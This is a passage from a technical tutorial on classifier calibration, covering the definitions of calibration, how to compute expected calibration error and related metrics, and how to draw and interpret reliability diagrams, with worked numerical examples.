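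### Which definitions imply which

Full calibration implies the other three. Any group in the other definitions, such as all inputs with confidence 0.6, is made up of smaller groups of inputs that share the same predicted probability vector. If the class frequencies match the predictions in each smaller group, they also match when the groups are combined. For the same reason, top-label calibration implies confidence calibration.

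No other implications hold in general. For example, a model that always outputs (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) when the true class frequencies are (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) has top-label calibration, and therefore confidence calibration. It lacks classwise calibration because its probabilities for the second and third classes are wrong.

Classwise calibration doesn't guarantee confidence calibration either, as Silva Filho and colleagues show with 40 inputs in four groups of ten:

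| Model output | Inputs that belong to each class |
|---|---|
| (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 4, 2, 4 |
| (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) | 3, 4, 3 |
| (0.4, 0.6, 0.0) | 5, 5, 0 |
| (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) | 2, 7, 1 |

The first class has a probability of 0.4 for 20 inputs, and 8 of them (3 + 5), or 40 per cent, belong to it. The other probabilities also match the observed frequencies. But the confidence is 0.4 only in the first two rows, where 7 of the 20 predictions (4 + 3), or 35 per cent, are correct. The 0.4 in the third row counts towards classwise calibration but not confidence calibration, because the model predicts the second class there. Silva Filho and colleagues describe such cases as rare.

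The opposite case, confidence calibration without classwise calibration, occurs in practice. Kull and colleagues recalibrated a CIFAR-10 network with temperature scaling and then tested its calibration. At the 1 per cent level, they did not reject confidence calibration (p = 0.017) but did reject classwise calibration (p < 0.0001). The probabilities were systematically too high for one class and too low for another, which a single temperature cannot correct.

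With two classes, each probability determines the other, so top-label, classwise and full calibration are the same. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) notes this for classwise and full calibration. Vaicenavicius and colleagues and Silva Filho and colleagues also describe confidence calibration as equivalent. That is true if the confidence is the probability of a fixed class, such as "spam", but not if it is the probability of whichever class the model predicts, since the example with A and B is a counterexample that needs only two classes.

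A model can meet all three weaker definitions without being fully calibrated. Vaicenavicius and colleagues demonstrated this with the six orderings of (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). In a variant that is easier to check, a model outputs the six orderings of (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) equally often. The true frequencies are the output plus (0.1, −0.1, 0) for the three even orderings and the output minus (0.1, −0.1, 0) for the three odd ones.

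| Ordering | Model output | True frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Even | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) |
| Even | (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) | (0.3, 0.4, 0.3) |
| Even | (0.3, 0.2, 0.5) | (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) |
| Odd | (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) | (0.4, 0.3, 0.3) |
| Odd | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) |
| Odd | (0.2, 0.3, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.4, 0.5) |

The first class has a probability of 0.5 in two rows, one even and one odd. Its true frequencies there are 0.6 and 0.4, which average 0.5. Each class takes each of its probability values in exactly one even and one odd row, so the errors cancel and classwise calibration holds. The confidence is always 0.5. Each class is the prediction in two rows, and its true frequency averages 0.5 across them, so top-label and confidence calibration also hold. But the true frequencies differ from the output in every row, so full calibration fails for every input.

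### Why full calibration is hard to measure

Confidence is a single number between 0 and 1, so ten intervals are enough to sort the predictions into groups. A probability vector has a value for each class, and the number of possible vectors grows very quickly. If a model's probabilities were all multiples of 0.1, it could output this many different vectors:

| Classes | Possible vectors |
|---|---|
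| 2 | 11 |
| 3 | 66 |
| 5 | 1,001 |
| 10 | 92,378 |
| 77 | about 3.5 trillion |

BANKING77 has only 13,083 messages, so almost every group would be empty. Steps of 0.1 are also too coarse for 77 classes, because a probability of 1/77 would round to zero. Gupta and Ramdas consider full calibration infeasible to verify even with only four or five classes.

A cleverer test cannot avoid the problem entirely. Gopalan, Hu and Rothblum (2024) proved in *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* that the number of labelled examples needed to tell a fully calibrated model from one that is far from calibrated can grow exponentially with the number of classes. Their proof compares two situations. In the first, the true class is drawn at random from the predicted probability vector each time that vector occurs, so the model is fully calibrated. In the second, the true class for each vector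 is drawn once at the start and stays the same whenever the vector occurs. The data look the same in both situations until some vector occurs a second time. If 3.5 trillion vectors were equally likely, the first repeat would typically take about two million messages.

Real models output some probability vectors more often than others, and assuming that similar vectors have similar errors can make those errors easier to estimate. *V-ECE* (Berta, Braun and colleagues, 2026) estimates the error of the whole vector along these lines, without a grid.

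A simpler option is to merge classes. Vaicenavicius and colleagues combined the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into three groups and compared the total predicted probability of each group with how often it occurred. A fully calibrated model stays fully calibrated after merging, so miscalibration on the merged classes rules out full calibration. However, a model can be calibrated on the merged classes without being calibrated on the original ones.

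### Matching the definition to the use

Confidence calibration is enough when software accepts answers above a single threshold and passes the rest to a person, and all errors are equally serious. In the example with A and B, an operator who accepts every answer with a confidence of 0.6 will find that 40 per cent of them are wrong, as the confidence implies. More of those errors come from B, but that doesn't matter to this operator.

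Top-label calibration is the better choice when the predicted classes lead to different actions. If predicting "compromised card" blocks the card and predicting "transfer timing" only sends a help page, the bank needs to know how often "compromised card" predictions in particular are right. Gupta and Ramdas would replace confidence calibration with top-label calibration, because users always see the predicted class along with the confidence. But the same reasoning would require full calibration whenever users see the whole probability vector, and that is rarely possible to check. How finely to group the predictions depends on the decision and the amount of data.

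Classwise calibration matters when a class's probability is used even though the model predicts another class, as in the earlier example of a bank that blocks a card when "compromised card" has a probability above 0.1. It also matters for estimating how many messages belong to a class. If a classwise-calibrated model gives each of 10,000 messages a probability of 0.05 for "compromised card", about 500 of them should belong to that class. Top-label calibration does not guarantee this count, because the model predicts another class for all 10,000 messages. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026), a study of language models in many languages, describes a classwise measure called "static calibration error" alongside the usual ECE.

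Classwise calibration may not be enough if someone adds probabilities together. Gopalan and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose probabilities for "cat" and "dog" are each calibrated, but whose total for "cat or dog" is not. The same can happen when a bank sends two card intents to one team and adds their probabilities. Suppose there are three equally large groups of messages. In the first group, the model gives both intents 0.4, and each has a true frequency of 0.3. In the second group it gives 0.4 only to the first intent, and in the third only to the second intent, each with a true frequency of 0.5. Each intent's 0.4 is right on average, but in the first group the total is 0.8 and the true frequency is only 0.6. This problem requires at least four classes, because with three, the total for two classes is one minus the probability of the third. The bank can check this total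 by treating the two intents as one class.

Full calibration is the right standard when a later calculation, such as an expected cost, uses the whole vector. In the example with six orderings, suppose that waiting costs 10 units if the first class is correct, nothing if the second is, and 5 if the third is. The expected cost of waiting is 6 under the model's output (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), but 7 under the true frequencies (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). If acting at once costs 6.5, someone relying on the model's probabilities would wait, although acting is cheaper. Someone who knows the costs in advance can instead compare predicted with actual costs on labelled messages, which needs far less data than testing every vector.

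The stricter definitions also need more data than confidence calibration. A test set of 3,000 messages spread evenly over 77 predicted intents has about 39 for each. At an accuracy of 80 per cent, the standard error of the measured accuracy for one intent is about 6 percentage points, even before the messages are split by confidence. With a long list of classes, it is more realistic to measure confidence calibration for the whole list and to collect extra labels for the few classes where a mistake is serious.

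## Computing the expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) measures how far a model is, on average, from confidence calibration. The name refers both to the true value over all the inputs the model might receive and to the estimate that software computes from a test set.

The property is

E[ |P(prediction is correct | confidence) − confidence| ],

where E is the average over the confidences the model produces. At each level of confidence, it takes the gap between the confidence and the chance of being correct and ignores the sign. Common levels count for more in the average than rare ones.

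This value is hard to compute directly from a test set because few predictions have exactly the same confidence. Grouping them by confidence leaves most groups with one prediction, and the accuracy of such a group is either 0 or 1. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 1,000 predictions whose confidences are all slightly different but close to 0.8. About 800 predictions will be right, with a gap of about 0.2 each, and about 200 will be wrong, with a gap of about 0.8 each. The average gap is about 0.32, although the true calibration error is zero.

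The usual solution is to group predictions with similar confidence into bins and compare each bin's average confidence with its accuracy. Guo and colleagues show that the result approaches a stepwise approximation of the true average as the test set grows. But *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) points out that chance affects the averages in each bin and that opposite errors within a bin can cancel. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, notes that several authors take the E in ECE to mean "empirical" or "estimated" instead of "expected".

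### The calculation

1. For each test item, record the confidence and whether the prediction was correct (1) or not (0).
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into bins, usually of equal width, and assign each prediction to the bin that contains its confidence.
3. In each bin that isn't empty, count the predictions and compute their mean confidence and their accuracy.
4. Take the absolute difference between accuracy and mean confidence, multiply it by the bin's share of all predictions, and add up the results.

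With n predictions in total and n_b in bin b, the formula is

ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy(b) − mean confidence(b)|.

The table applies this to 1,000 invented predictions and ten bins of equal width, six of which are empty.

| Bin | Predictions | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.5 | 100 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.0050 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 150 | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0.0225 |
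| 0.8–0.9 | 250 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.0375 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.06 | 0.0300 |
| Total | 1,000 | 0.845 | 0.75 | | 0.0950 |

The ECE is 0.095, or 9.5 percentage points. Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021), in *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, give an equivalent formula that is easier to picture. In each bin, they add up the differences between correctness and confidence. The 250 confidences in the third row sum to 212.5, so a calibrated model would be right about 212 times, but this one was right 175 times. The shortfalls in the four bins are 5, 22.5, 37.5 and 30, for a total shortfall of 95 correct answers per 1,000.

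The number of classes doesn't appear in the formula. *How Flawed Is ECE?* (2024) explains that this ECE is the same as the two-class ECE for the question "is the prediction correct?", with the confidence as the probability of "yes". A function written for two classes therefore also works for 77 classes if you pass it the confidences and the ones and zeros from step 1.

In this example, the ECE equals the mean confidence minus the accuracy, 0.845 − 0.75 = 0.095, because the model is overconfident in every bin. If its accuracy in the second bin were 0.80 instead of 0.50, it would be underconfident there by 0.15. The gap would be the same size as before, so the ECE would still be 0.095, but overall accuracy would rise to 0.795 and the difference from the mean confidence would shrink to 0.05.

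The ECE is never smaller than the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy, whatever the bins, because gaps with different signs can cancel in that difference but not in the ECE. When a paper gives only the two averages, their difference is therefore a lower bound on the ECE. In Khan and Misri's test of the decision model Laya, mean confidence was 0.947 and accuracy was 0.722, so the ECE on those questions was at least 0.225.

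### Details that change the result

The formula uses the mean confidence in each bin, but some reliability diagrams use the bin's midpoint, and code written for these diagrams may do the same. In the example, the last bin has a midpoint of 0.95 and a mean confidence of 0.98. Using midpoints would reduce that bin's gap between confidence and accuracy to 0.03 and the ECE to 0.080. Lane warns that midpoints can mislead when the confidences are not spread evenly across the bin. A calibrated model whose confidence was always 0.99 would have an ECE of 0.04 with midpoints and zero with means.

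Bin edges matter when many confidences fall exactly on them. Guo and colleagues include the upper edge of each bin and exclude the lower one, so a confidence of 0.9 belongs to the bin from 0.8 to 0.9, and a confidence of 1 belongs to the last bin. If code includes the lower edge instead, a confidence of 1 falls outside every bin unless the programmer adds it to the last one.

Code that leaves a confidence of exactly 1 out of the last bin can easily drop predictions from a language model, because that value is common when a service rounds its probabilities or when all the sampled answers agree. Suppose that 200 of the 500 predictions in the last bin have a confidence of 1 and that 190 of them are correct. Dropping these 200 lowers the ECE to 0.085 if the code still divides by 1,000, and raises it to 0.106 if the code divides by the remaining 800. Checking that the bin counts add up to the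 size of the test set guards against this mistake.

If the bins exclude their lower edges, a confidence of exactly 0 also falls in no bin. The highest class probability is never 0, but a confidence that the model states in words can be, and so can the rounded probability of a single class.

With K classes, the confidence is at least 1/K, because K probabilities that sum to one can't all be smaller than 1/K. With four classes and ten bins, the two bins below 0.2 must be empty, and the next bin can hold only confidences from 0.25 to 0.3. Empty bins add nothing to the ECE, but code must skip them to avoid dividing by zero. If a bin that should be empty contains predictions, the numbers are probably not class probabilities. Someone may have forgotten to divide the label probabilities by their sum, or may have used Jev's separate "confidence" score, which starts at 0.

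### Maximum, root-mean-square and signed errors

Other measures combine the same gaps differently. The maximum calibration error (MCE) is the largest gap in any bin. The root-mean-square error squares each gap, takes the weighted average and then takes the square root, so large gaps count for more. The signed gap is the mean confidence minus the accuracy over all predictions, so it needs no bins. It is positive for overconfidence and negative for underconfidence. The table gives all four measures for the example and for the version with an underconfident second bin.

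| Measure | Overconfident in all bins | Underconfident in the second bin |
|---|---|---|
| Signed gap | +0.095 | +0.050 |
| ECE | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Root-mean-square error | 0.105 | 0.105 |
| Maximum calibration error | 0.150 | 0.150 |

The maximum error is meant for high-risk uses, where a large error at one level of confidence is unacceptable even if it is rare. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) recommends it there because an average can hide large errors. However, the maximum does not account for how many predictions are in the bin. After one recalibration, a network that Guo and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 had an ECE of 0.54 per cent and a maximum error of 72.64 per cent. The bin with that error can have held at most 74 of the 10,000 test pictures, because a larger bin would have pushed the ECE above 0.54 per cent. Guo and colleagues describe the maximum as very sensitive to the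 choice of bins and less suitable for small test sets.

The root-mean-square error is a compromise between the ECE and the maximum. Lane cites tests on synthetic data in which it missed fewer cases of miscalibration than the ECE did. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* also defines a "calibration error" that adds up the gaps without weights, so a bin with one prediction counts as much as a bin with 500. This gives 0.41 for the example. The book recommends the ECE instead, which is more stable.

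When all four measures in the table use the same bins, the size of the signed gap is at most the ECE, which is at most the root-mean-square error, which is at most the maximum. Published figures sometimes break this rule. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* (2024) lists an ECE of 3.60 per cent and a maximum of 1.52 per cent for the same image classifier. This could happen if the code multiplied each gap by its bin's share of the predictions before choosing the largest.

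*Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* reports an ECE of 0.317 and a root-mean-square error of 0.071 for one language model on one benchmark. The different bins that the paper describes for the two measures are unlikely to explain the difference. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 0.317, and the root-mean-square error would be at least that large with any choice of bins. These figures may therefore not be comparable with those from other papers.

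Names and abbreviations also cause confusion. Lane uses "MCE" for both the maximum error and a classwise error, and notes that one group of researchers calls the root-mean-square version "the calibration error".

### Classwise ECE and long lists of classes

Classwise ECE measures classwise calibration. For each class k, it puts all the test items into bins by their probability for k, including the items for which the model predicted another class. It then compares the mean probability in each bin with the share of items that belong to k:

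ECE_k = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |share in class k(b) − mean probability of k(b)|.

Most definitions average the ECE_k over the K classes. With many classes, this average can look tiny even when the model is poorly calibrated. Suppose a model classifies 7,700 messages, 100 for each of 77 intents, and predicts each intent 100 times. Its confidence is always 0.95, and it divides the other 0.05 equally among the remaining 76 intents. If its accuracy is 70 per cent and its errors are spread evenly, the ordinary ECE is 0.25, which is very poor, but the average of the ECE_k is only about 0.0065.

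For any one intent, only 100 messages have a probability of 0.95, and 70 of them belong to it. The gap of 0.25 has a weight of 1/77, so it contributes 0.0032. The other 7,600 messages have a probability of about 0.0007, and 30 of them (0.4 per cent) belong to the intent. This gap is only 0.0033, but its weight is 76/77, so it also contributes 0.0032. The total is 0.0065 for each intent, so the average is also 0.0065. Someone used to ordinary ECE values would take this to mean that the model was almost perfectly calibrated.

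No model could do much worse on this scale, because the average error over 77 classes can't exceed 2/77, or 0.026. The error for a class is at most the sum of its mean probability and its frequency. Over all classes, the mean probabilities add up to 1 and so do the frequencies, so the errors add up to at most 2.

For this reason, some papers add the class errors instead of averaging them. The sum is 0.50 in the example and can be at most 2 for any number of classes. Berta and colleagues define the multiclass error as such a sum. *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes* describes classwise ECE as an average in the text, but its formula is a sum. The two versions differ by a factor of 77 for BANKING77, so a classwise figure is hard to interpret unless the paper specifies which version it used.

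The same paper argues that classwise ECE mostly measures whether probabilities near zero are calibrated, because the lowest bin has much more weight than the highest. With 77 balanced classes and an accurate model, the lowest bin has about 76 times the weight of the highest. But gaps near zero tend to be much smaller, and in the example the two bins contribute equally. Lane describes a variant that leaves out probabilities below a threshold, such as 0.01, so that they don't outweigh the rest. Another option, from Silva Filho and colleagues, is to report the largest ECE_k, which identifies the class with the worst calibration.

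The averaged version is easier to read when there are few classes. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling*, report both measures for language models on four-option questions. Mistral-7B had an ordinary ECE of 0.335 and a classwise ECE of 0.172, while Vicuna-7B had 0.058 and 0.065. The choice of measure can also change which correction method looks best. Among the methods they tried on Mistral-7B with training data from a different domain, their own had the lowest ordinary ECE, but another had the lowest classwise ECE.

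Classwise ECE is also easy to improve without improving the model. *Intra Order-preserving Functions for Calibration of Multi-Class Neural Networks* (2020) divided all the logits by a large number, which makes every probability almost equal to 1/K. All the probabilities then fall into one bin. If the classes are equally common, each makes up about 1/K of that bin, so classwise ECE is close to zero. In most of the paper's tests, this trick beat genuine recalibration methods by a wide margin. It would show up in ordinary ECE, because confidence falls while the predicted classes, and therefore accuracy, stay the same. A model that sorts messages into 77 intents with 75 per cent accuracy would have a confidence of about 0.013 and an ECE of 0.74.

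### What the ECE leaves out

The ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. The model in the first example is overconfident, with a mean confidence of 0.845, an accuracy of 0.75 and an ECE of 0.095. An underconfident model with the same confidences and an accuracy of 0.94 could have the same ECE.

The ECE also does not measure how well the model tells inputs apart. A model that always predicts the class frequencies can have a low ECE, even though it gives every input the same prediction. Choosing a correction by its ECE alone can therefore lead to a much less accurate model. One of the methods that Jin and colleagues tested on Mistral-7B reduced the ECE from 0.335 to 0.092 but cut accuracy from 59.8 to 25.8 per cent, about the same as guessing among four options.

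A correction can also make the confidence less useful without changing the predicted classes. In *Confidence Calibration of Classifiers with Many Classes*, the method with the best ECE overall replaced the confidences with about ten distinct values. For one CIFAR-10 network, this lowered the AUROC, the chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than an incorrect one, from 0.921 to 0.847, because many correct and incorrect answers now had the same confidence.

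A low ECE is also less informative when accuracy is high. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that uniformly high confidence can then produce a deceptively low value. For example, a model that is right 98 per cent of the time and always has a confidence of 1 has an ECE of only 0.02, although its confidence does not help identify its errors.

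Finally, an average can hide a group for which the model does badly. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 messages are in Welsh, and the model's confidence on them is 0.9 but its accuracy is 0.5. They add at most 0.02 to the ECE. *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction* (2026), a study of models that classify patients' conditions, found substantially higher calibration error for the positive class than for the negative class, whatever the number of bins. Finding a problem like this requires a separate ECE for each group, because changing the bins doesn't reveal it. The groups should be defined by something the user can recognise in advance, such as the language or the predicted intent, rather than by the true class.

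### What to report with the ECE

An ECE is easier to interpret and reproduce with the following information:

- Accuracy and mean confidence. Together they give the signed gap, and accuracy reveals whether a correction has damaged the predictions.
- NLL or the Brier score, including which version. For an ImageNet network in Guo and colleagues' tests, one recalibration method reduced the ECE from 6.28 to 4.52 per cent, but the NLL rose from 0.93 to 1.47 and the error rate from 22.6 to 48.3 per cent.
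- The number of test items. Lane notes that the ECE tends to fall as the test set grows, even if the model's calibration is the same.
- The bins: how many there are, whether they have equal widths or equal counts, and whether the code uses mean confidences or midpoints. If the number depends on the data, the rule should be stated. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026), for example, uses as many bins as possible while accuracy still rises from each bin to the next.
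- The type of ECE. For classwise ECE, this includes whether it is an average or a sum over the classes.
- The readout, including the prompt, the labels and any correction for label or position bias, because the same model can have a very different ECE with another readout.

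## Drawing and reading a reliability diagram

A reliability diagram plots the accuracy of a model's predictions against their confidence. It can use the same bins as the ECE, but it also shows at which levels of confidence the model is miscalibrated and in which direction. To draw one:

1. Compute the mean confidence and the accuracy in each bin, as for the ECE.
2. Plot a point for each bin that isn't empty, with mean confidence on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical axis.
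3. Draw the diagonal, where accuracy equals confidence.
4. Underneath, draw a histogram of the confidences on the same horizontal axis.

The plot below shows the 1,000 invented predictions from the ECE calculation. The dots mark the diagonal and the circles mark the four bins, rounded to the nearest row. The counts at the bottom replace the histogram.

```
Accuracy
1.0 |                              .
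0.9 |                         .   o
0.8 |                    .
0.7 |               .      o
0.6 |          .
0.5 |     .      o
0.4 |. o
    +-------------------------------
    0.4  0.5  0.6  0.7  0.8  0.9  1.0   Confidence
      100   0   150   0   250  500      Predictions
```

All four points lie below the diagonal, so the model is overconfident in every bin that contains predictions. Accuracy rises with confidence, from 40 per cent in the lowest bin to 92 per cent in the highest. The largest gaps are in the two middle bins, where accuracy is 15 percentage points below confidence. Half of the predictions are in the last bin, where the gap is 6 points.

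Guo and colleagues warn that the points alone don't show how many predictions each one represents, so the histogram is necessary. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) asked language models to forecast the outcomes of prediction-market questions and state their confidence. GPT-5.2-XHigh made one prediction with confidence below 50 per cent and 104 with confidence of 90 per cent or more, of which only 33.7 per cent were right. Without the counts, the single prediction would look as important as the 104.

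The maximum calibration error is the longest vertical distance between a point and the diagonal, which is 0.15 here. The ECE is the average of these distances, weighted by the bin counts in the histogram. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) shades the area between the curve and the diagonal and describes it as the total calibration gap, but that area matches the ECE only if the confidences are spread evenly across the bins. If 970 of the 1,000 predictions were in the last bin and 10 in each of the others, the points and the area would stay the same, but the ECE would fall from 0.095 to 0.062.

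### Common shapes

The shape of the curve helps to show whether temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number T, is likely to work.

| Shape | Meaning | Can a single temperature repair it? |
|---|---|---|
| Below the diagonal | Overconfident | Often, with T above 1 |
| Above the diagonal | Underconfident | Often, with T below 1 |
| Crosses the diagonal | Overconfident at some levels, underconfident at others | No |
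| Departs only in the middle | Miscalibrated at medium confidence | Only if the gap narrows gradually towards both ends |
| Nearly flat | Confidence says little about correctness | No |

A temperature above 1 lowers every confidence but leaves the predicted classes the same, so it moves the points left without moving them up or down. Suppose the example has four classes, and the three that the model didn't predict always share the remaining probability equally. A temperature of 1.45 would then move the points from 0.45, 0.65, 0.85 and 0.98 to about 0.38, 0.52, 0.70 and 0.91. The accuracies stay at 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.92, so the ECE would fall to about 0.01.

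A single temperature can't fix a curve that crosses the diagonal, because it moves all the points in the same direction. If a model is overconfident above 0.8 and underconfident below it, raising the temperature improves calibration above 0.8 but worsens it below. Berta and colleagues split the calibration error into an overconfident and an underconfident part, so this problem can also be seen numerically.

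A curve that departs from the diagonal only in the middle is harder to judge. Under the same assumptions, a temperature of 1.45 lowers a confidence of 0.85 by 0.15, but it lowers 0.30 by only 0.02 and 0.999 by 0.01. A wrong temperature would therefore produce a gap that is wide in the middle and shrinks towards both ends. But if the gap is confined to confidences between 0.6 and 0.7 and the neighbouring points lie on the diagonal, a temperature that closed the gap would move those points off the diagonal.

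*ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked models to answer four-option questions and state the probability that their answer was correct. The curve for Claude Opus 4.6 followed the diagonal closely, while the one for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was almost flat. If a model is right 70 per cent of the time at every confidence level, the best correction is to replace all its confidences with 0.7. Temperature scaling can't do this, because a very high temperature brings all the confidences close to 1/K, where K is the number of classes, a temperature near 0 brings them all close to 1, and the temperatures in between leave them spread out.

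### How a diagram can mislead

A bin with few predictions can put a point far from the diagonal even when the model is calibrated. If a calibrated model makes five predictions at a confidence of 0.55, there is a 13 per cent chance that at most one is right, which would put the point at 0.2 or lower. *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2021) plots 92 rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 equal-width bins. The three diagrams look very different, and one has a sharp spike from a bin with few forecasts. Using bins with equal numbers of forecasts did not fully solve the problem, because the same forecast value often occurred several times at the edge of a bin.

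**Lines across empty bins.** In the example, a line from the first point to the second would suggest an accuracy of 0.45 at a confidence of 0.55, where the model made no predictions. Posocco and Bonnefoy consider it questionable to read values between the points. Leaving gaps where bins are empty is safer.

Language models often give most of their answers a very high confidence. *UniJev* (Wang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemma4-26B-A4B on 764 text questions and found a mean confidence of 0.987 and an accuracy of 82.7 per cent. With that mean, at most about 13 per cent of the confidences can be 0.9 or lower. In a diagram with ten equal-width bins, the point for the top bin would therefore represent at least 87 per cent of the questions, and the other nine bins would share at most about 100 questions.

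The remedy is a second diagram that magnifies the top of the confidence range, with bin edges at, for example, 0.9, 0.95, 0.99 and 0.999. Suppose the 500 predictions in the example's last bin include 200 with a confidence of 0.95, of which 175 are correct, and 300 with a confidence of 0.999, of which 285 are correct. The original diagram still shows them as one point, with a mean confidence of about 0.98 and an accuracy of 0.92. But a confidence of 0.999 implies one error in 1,000 answers, and the actual error rate at that confidence is one in 20. This gap is only about 0.05 on an ordinary diagram, so it also helps to plot the error rate on a logarithmic scale.

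Reading the errors in this range can also reveal patterns that a diagram doesn't show. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) tested whether models could tell if one Japanese sentence follows from another. Three models made 262, 96 and 214 errors with a confidence above 0.95. More than 60 per cent of these involved either presuppositions or pairs of similar-looking sentences where one didn't follow from the other.

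In the earlier example of a model that is underconfident when it predicts A and equally overconfident when it predicts B, the diagram has one point, exactly on the diagonal. Drawing a separate panel for each predicted class puts one point above the diagonal and one below it.

With 77 intents, most panels would contain too few predictions to be useful, so they are worth drawing only for the most frequent intents and those where mistakes have serious consequences.

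A panel can also test classwise calibration by showing the probability of one class for every input. In such a panel, a point above the diagonal means the class is more common than the model predicted. Overconfidence makes low probabilities too low and high ones too high, so the curve lies above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right. *Probability aggregation in time-series* (2014) calls this a Z-shape. The opposite S-shape indicates underconfidence. With two classes, a single temperature can correct either shape if the curve crosses the diagonal at 0.5, because it moves probabilities on both sides towards or away from that value. For example, a temperature of 2 changes 0.9 to 0.75 and 0.1 to 0.25.

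### Intervals and consistency bands

Error bars help distinguish miscalibration from chance variation. They can be confidence intervals around each observed accuracy, which show what the true accuracy in that bin might be, or consistency bars, which show where each point would probably lie if the model were calibrated. *Increasing the Reliability of Reliability Diagrams* (Bröcker and Smith, 2006) introduced consistency bars for weather forecasts.

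The simplest way to compute consistency bars is simulation. Each repetition treats every confidence as the true chance of being correct, draws a random outcome for every prediction and computes the accuracy in each bin. After 1,000 repetitions, a bin's consistency bar is the range containing the middle 95 per cent of its simulated accuracies. Joining the bars gives a band around the diagonal. The table shows approximate values for the example.

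| Mean confidence | Predictions | Accuracy | 95% confidence interval | 95% consistency bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 100 | 0.40 | 0.30–0.50 | 0.35–0.55 |
| 0.65 | 150 | 0.50 | 0.42–0.58 | 0.57–0.73 |
| 0.85 | 250 | 0.70 | 0.64–0.76 | 0.81–0.89 |
| 0.98 | 500 | 0.92 | 0.90–0.94 | 0.97–0.99 |

Of the four gaps, only the one in the lowest bin could easily be due to chance. The gap in the last bin is one of the smallest, but it is strong evidence of overconfidence because the bin contains 500 predictions and a calibrated model would rarely be wrong there.

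Consistency bars are more reliable than simple confidence intervals in small bins. If a model gets all five predictions in a bin right, the usual formula for the standard error gives zero, which suggests the true accuracy is certainly 1. But a calibrated model with a confidence of 0.8 would get all five right 33 per cent of the time, so the consistency bar correctly includes this result.

A single point outside its bar is weak evidence of miscalibration, because with ten bins even a calibrated model has about a 40 per cent chance of at least one point outside its 95 per cent bar. Dimitriadis and colleagues note that such bands also assume independent test cases, or at least ones whose order doesn't matter. If 50 customers write about the same outage, the model will probably get most of those messages right or most of them wrong, so the true uncertainty is larger than the bars show.

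### Isotonic diagrams

Dimitriadis and colleagues use isotonic regression, which finds the best-fitting curve that never goes down, so they don't have to choose bins. They assume accuracy never falls as confidence rises.

The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm computes this curve. It sorts the predictions by confidence and gives each an initial estimated accuracy of 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Whenever an estimate is lower than the one before it, the algorithm merges the two and gives both their average. It then compares the merged group with the one before it. The table shows the result for eight invented predictions.

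| Confidence | Correct | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.55 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 0.90 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 |

The correct prediction at 0.55 comes before a wrong one at 0.60, so the algorithm merges them and estimates 0.50 for both. It also merges the predictions at 0.80 and 0.85, which gives 0.50. That is below the estimate of 1 at 0.70, so the algorithm adds the prediction at 0.70 to the group, and the estimate becomes 2/3. With so few predictions, the estimates of 0 and 1 at the ends are not credible.

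The diagram plots the estimates against the confidences. Each group appears as a flat segment, which is like a bin except that the data determine its edges. A long flat segment means that differences in confidence within that range carry little information about the outcome. For one of the weather models in Niamey, a single segment covered all forecasts from 40 to 81 per cent, and it rained on 48 per cent of those days.

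In *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020), an earlier version of the same paper, Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan compared the method with fixed and equal-count bins on simulated data. The isotonic estimates had the smallest mean squared error at every sample size. However, the simulated forecasts were all calibrated, so the method's assumption that the curve never falls was true. If a model were right on 95 per cent of its answers with a confidence of 0.9 but on only 90 per cent of an equal number with a confidence of 0.99, the isotonic curve would show 92.5 per cent for both. A binned diagram drawn alongside it would show the drop.

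### Kernel-smoothed diagrams

Błasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, replace the bins with a moving weighted average. The estimated accuracy at confidence t is

Σ K(t, c_i) y_i / Σ K(t, c_i),

where c_i is the confidence of prediction i, y_i is 1 if it was correct and 0 if not, and the weight K follows a bell curve that is highest when c_i equals t. The width of the bell curve is the bandwidth, σ. With a bandwidth of 0.1, the estimate at 0.80 for the eight predictions above is 0.72. The prediction at 0.80 has a weight of 1, those at 0.70 and 0.90 have about 0.61, and the one at 0.60 has about 0.14. To reduce distortion near 0 and 1, the method reflects the part of the bell curve that extends beyond these limits back into the range.

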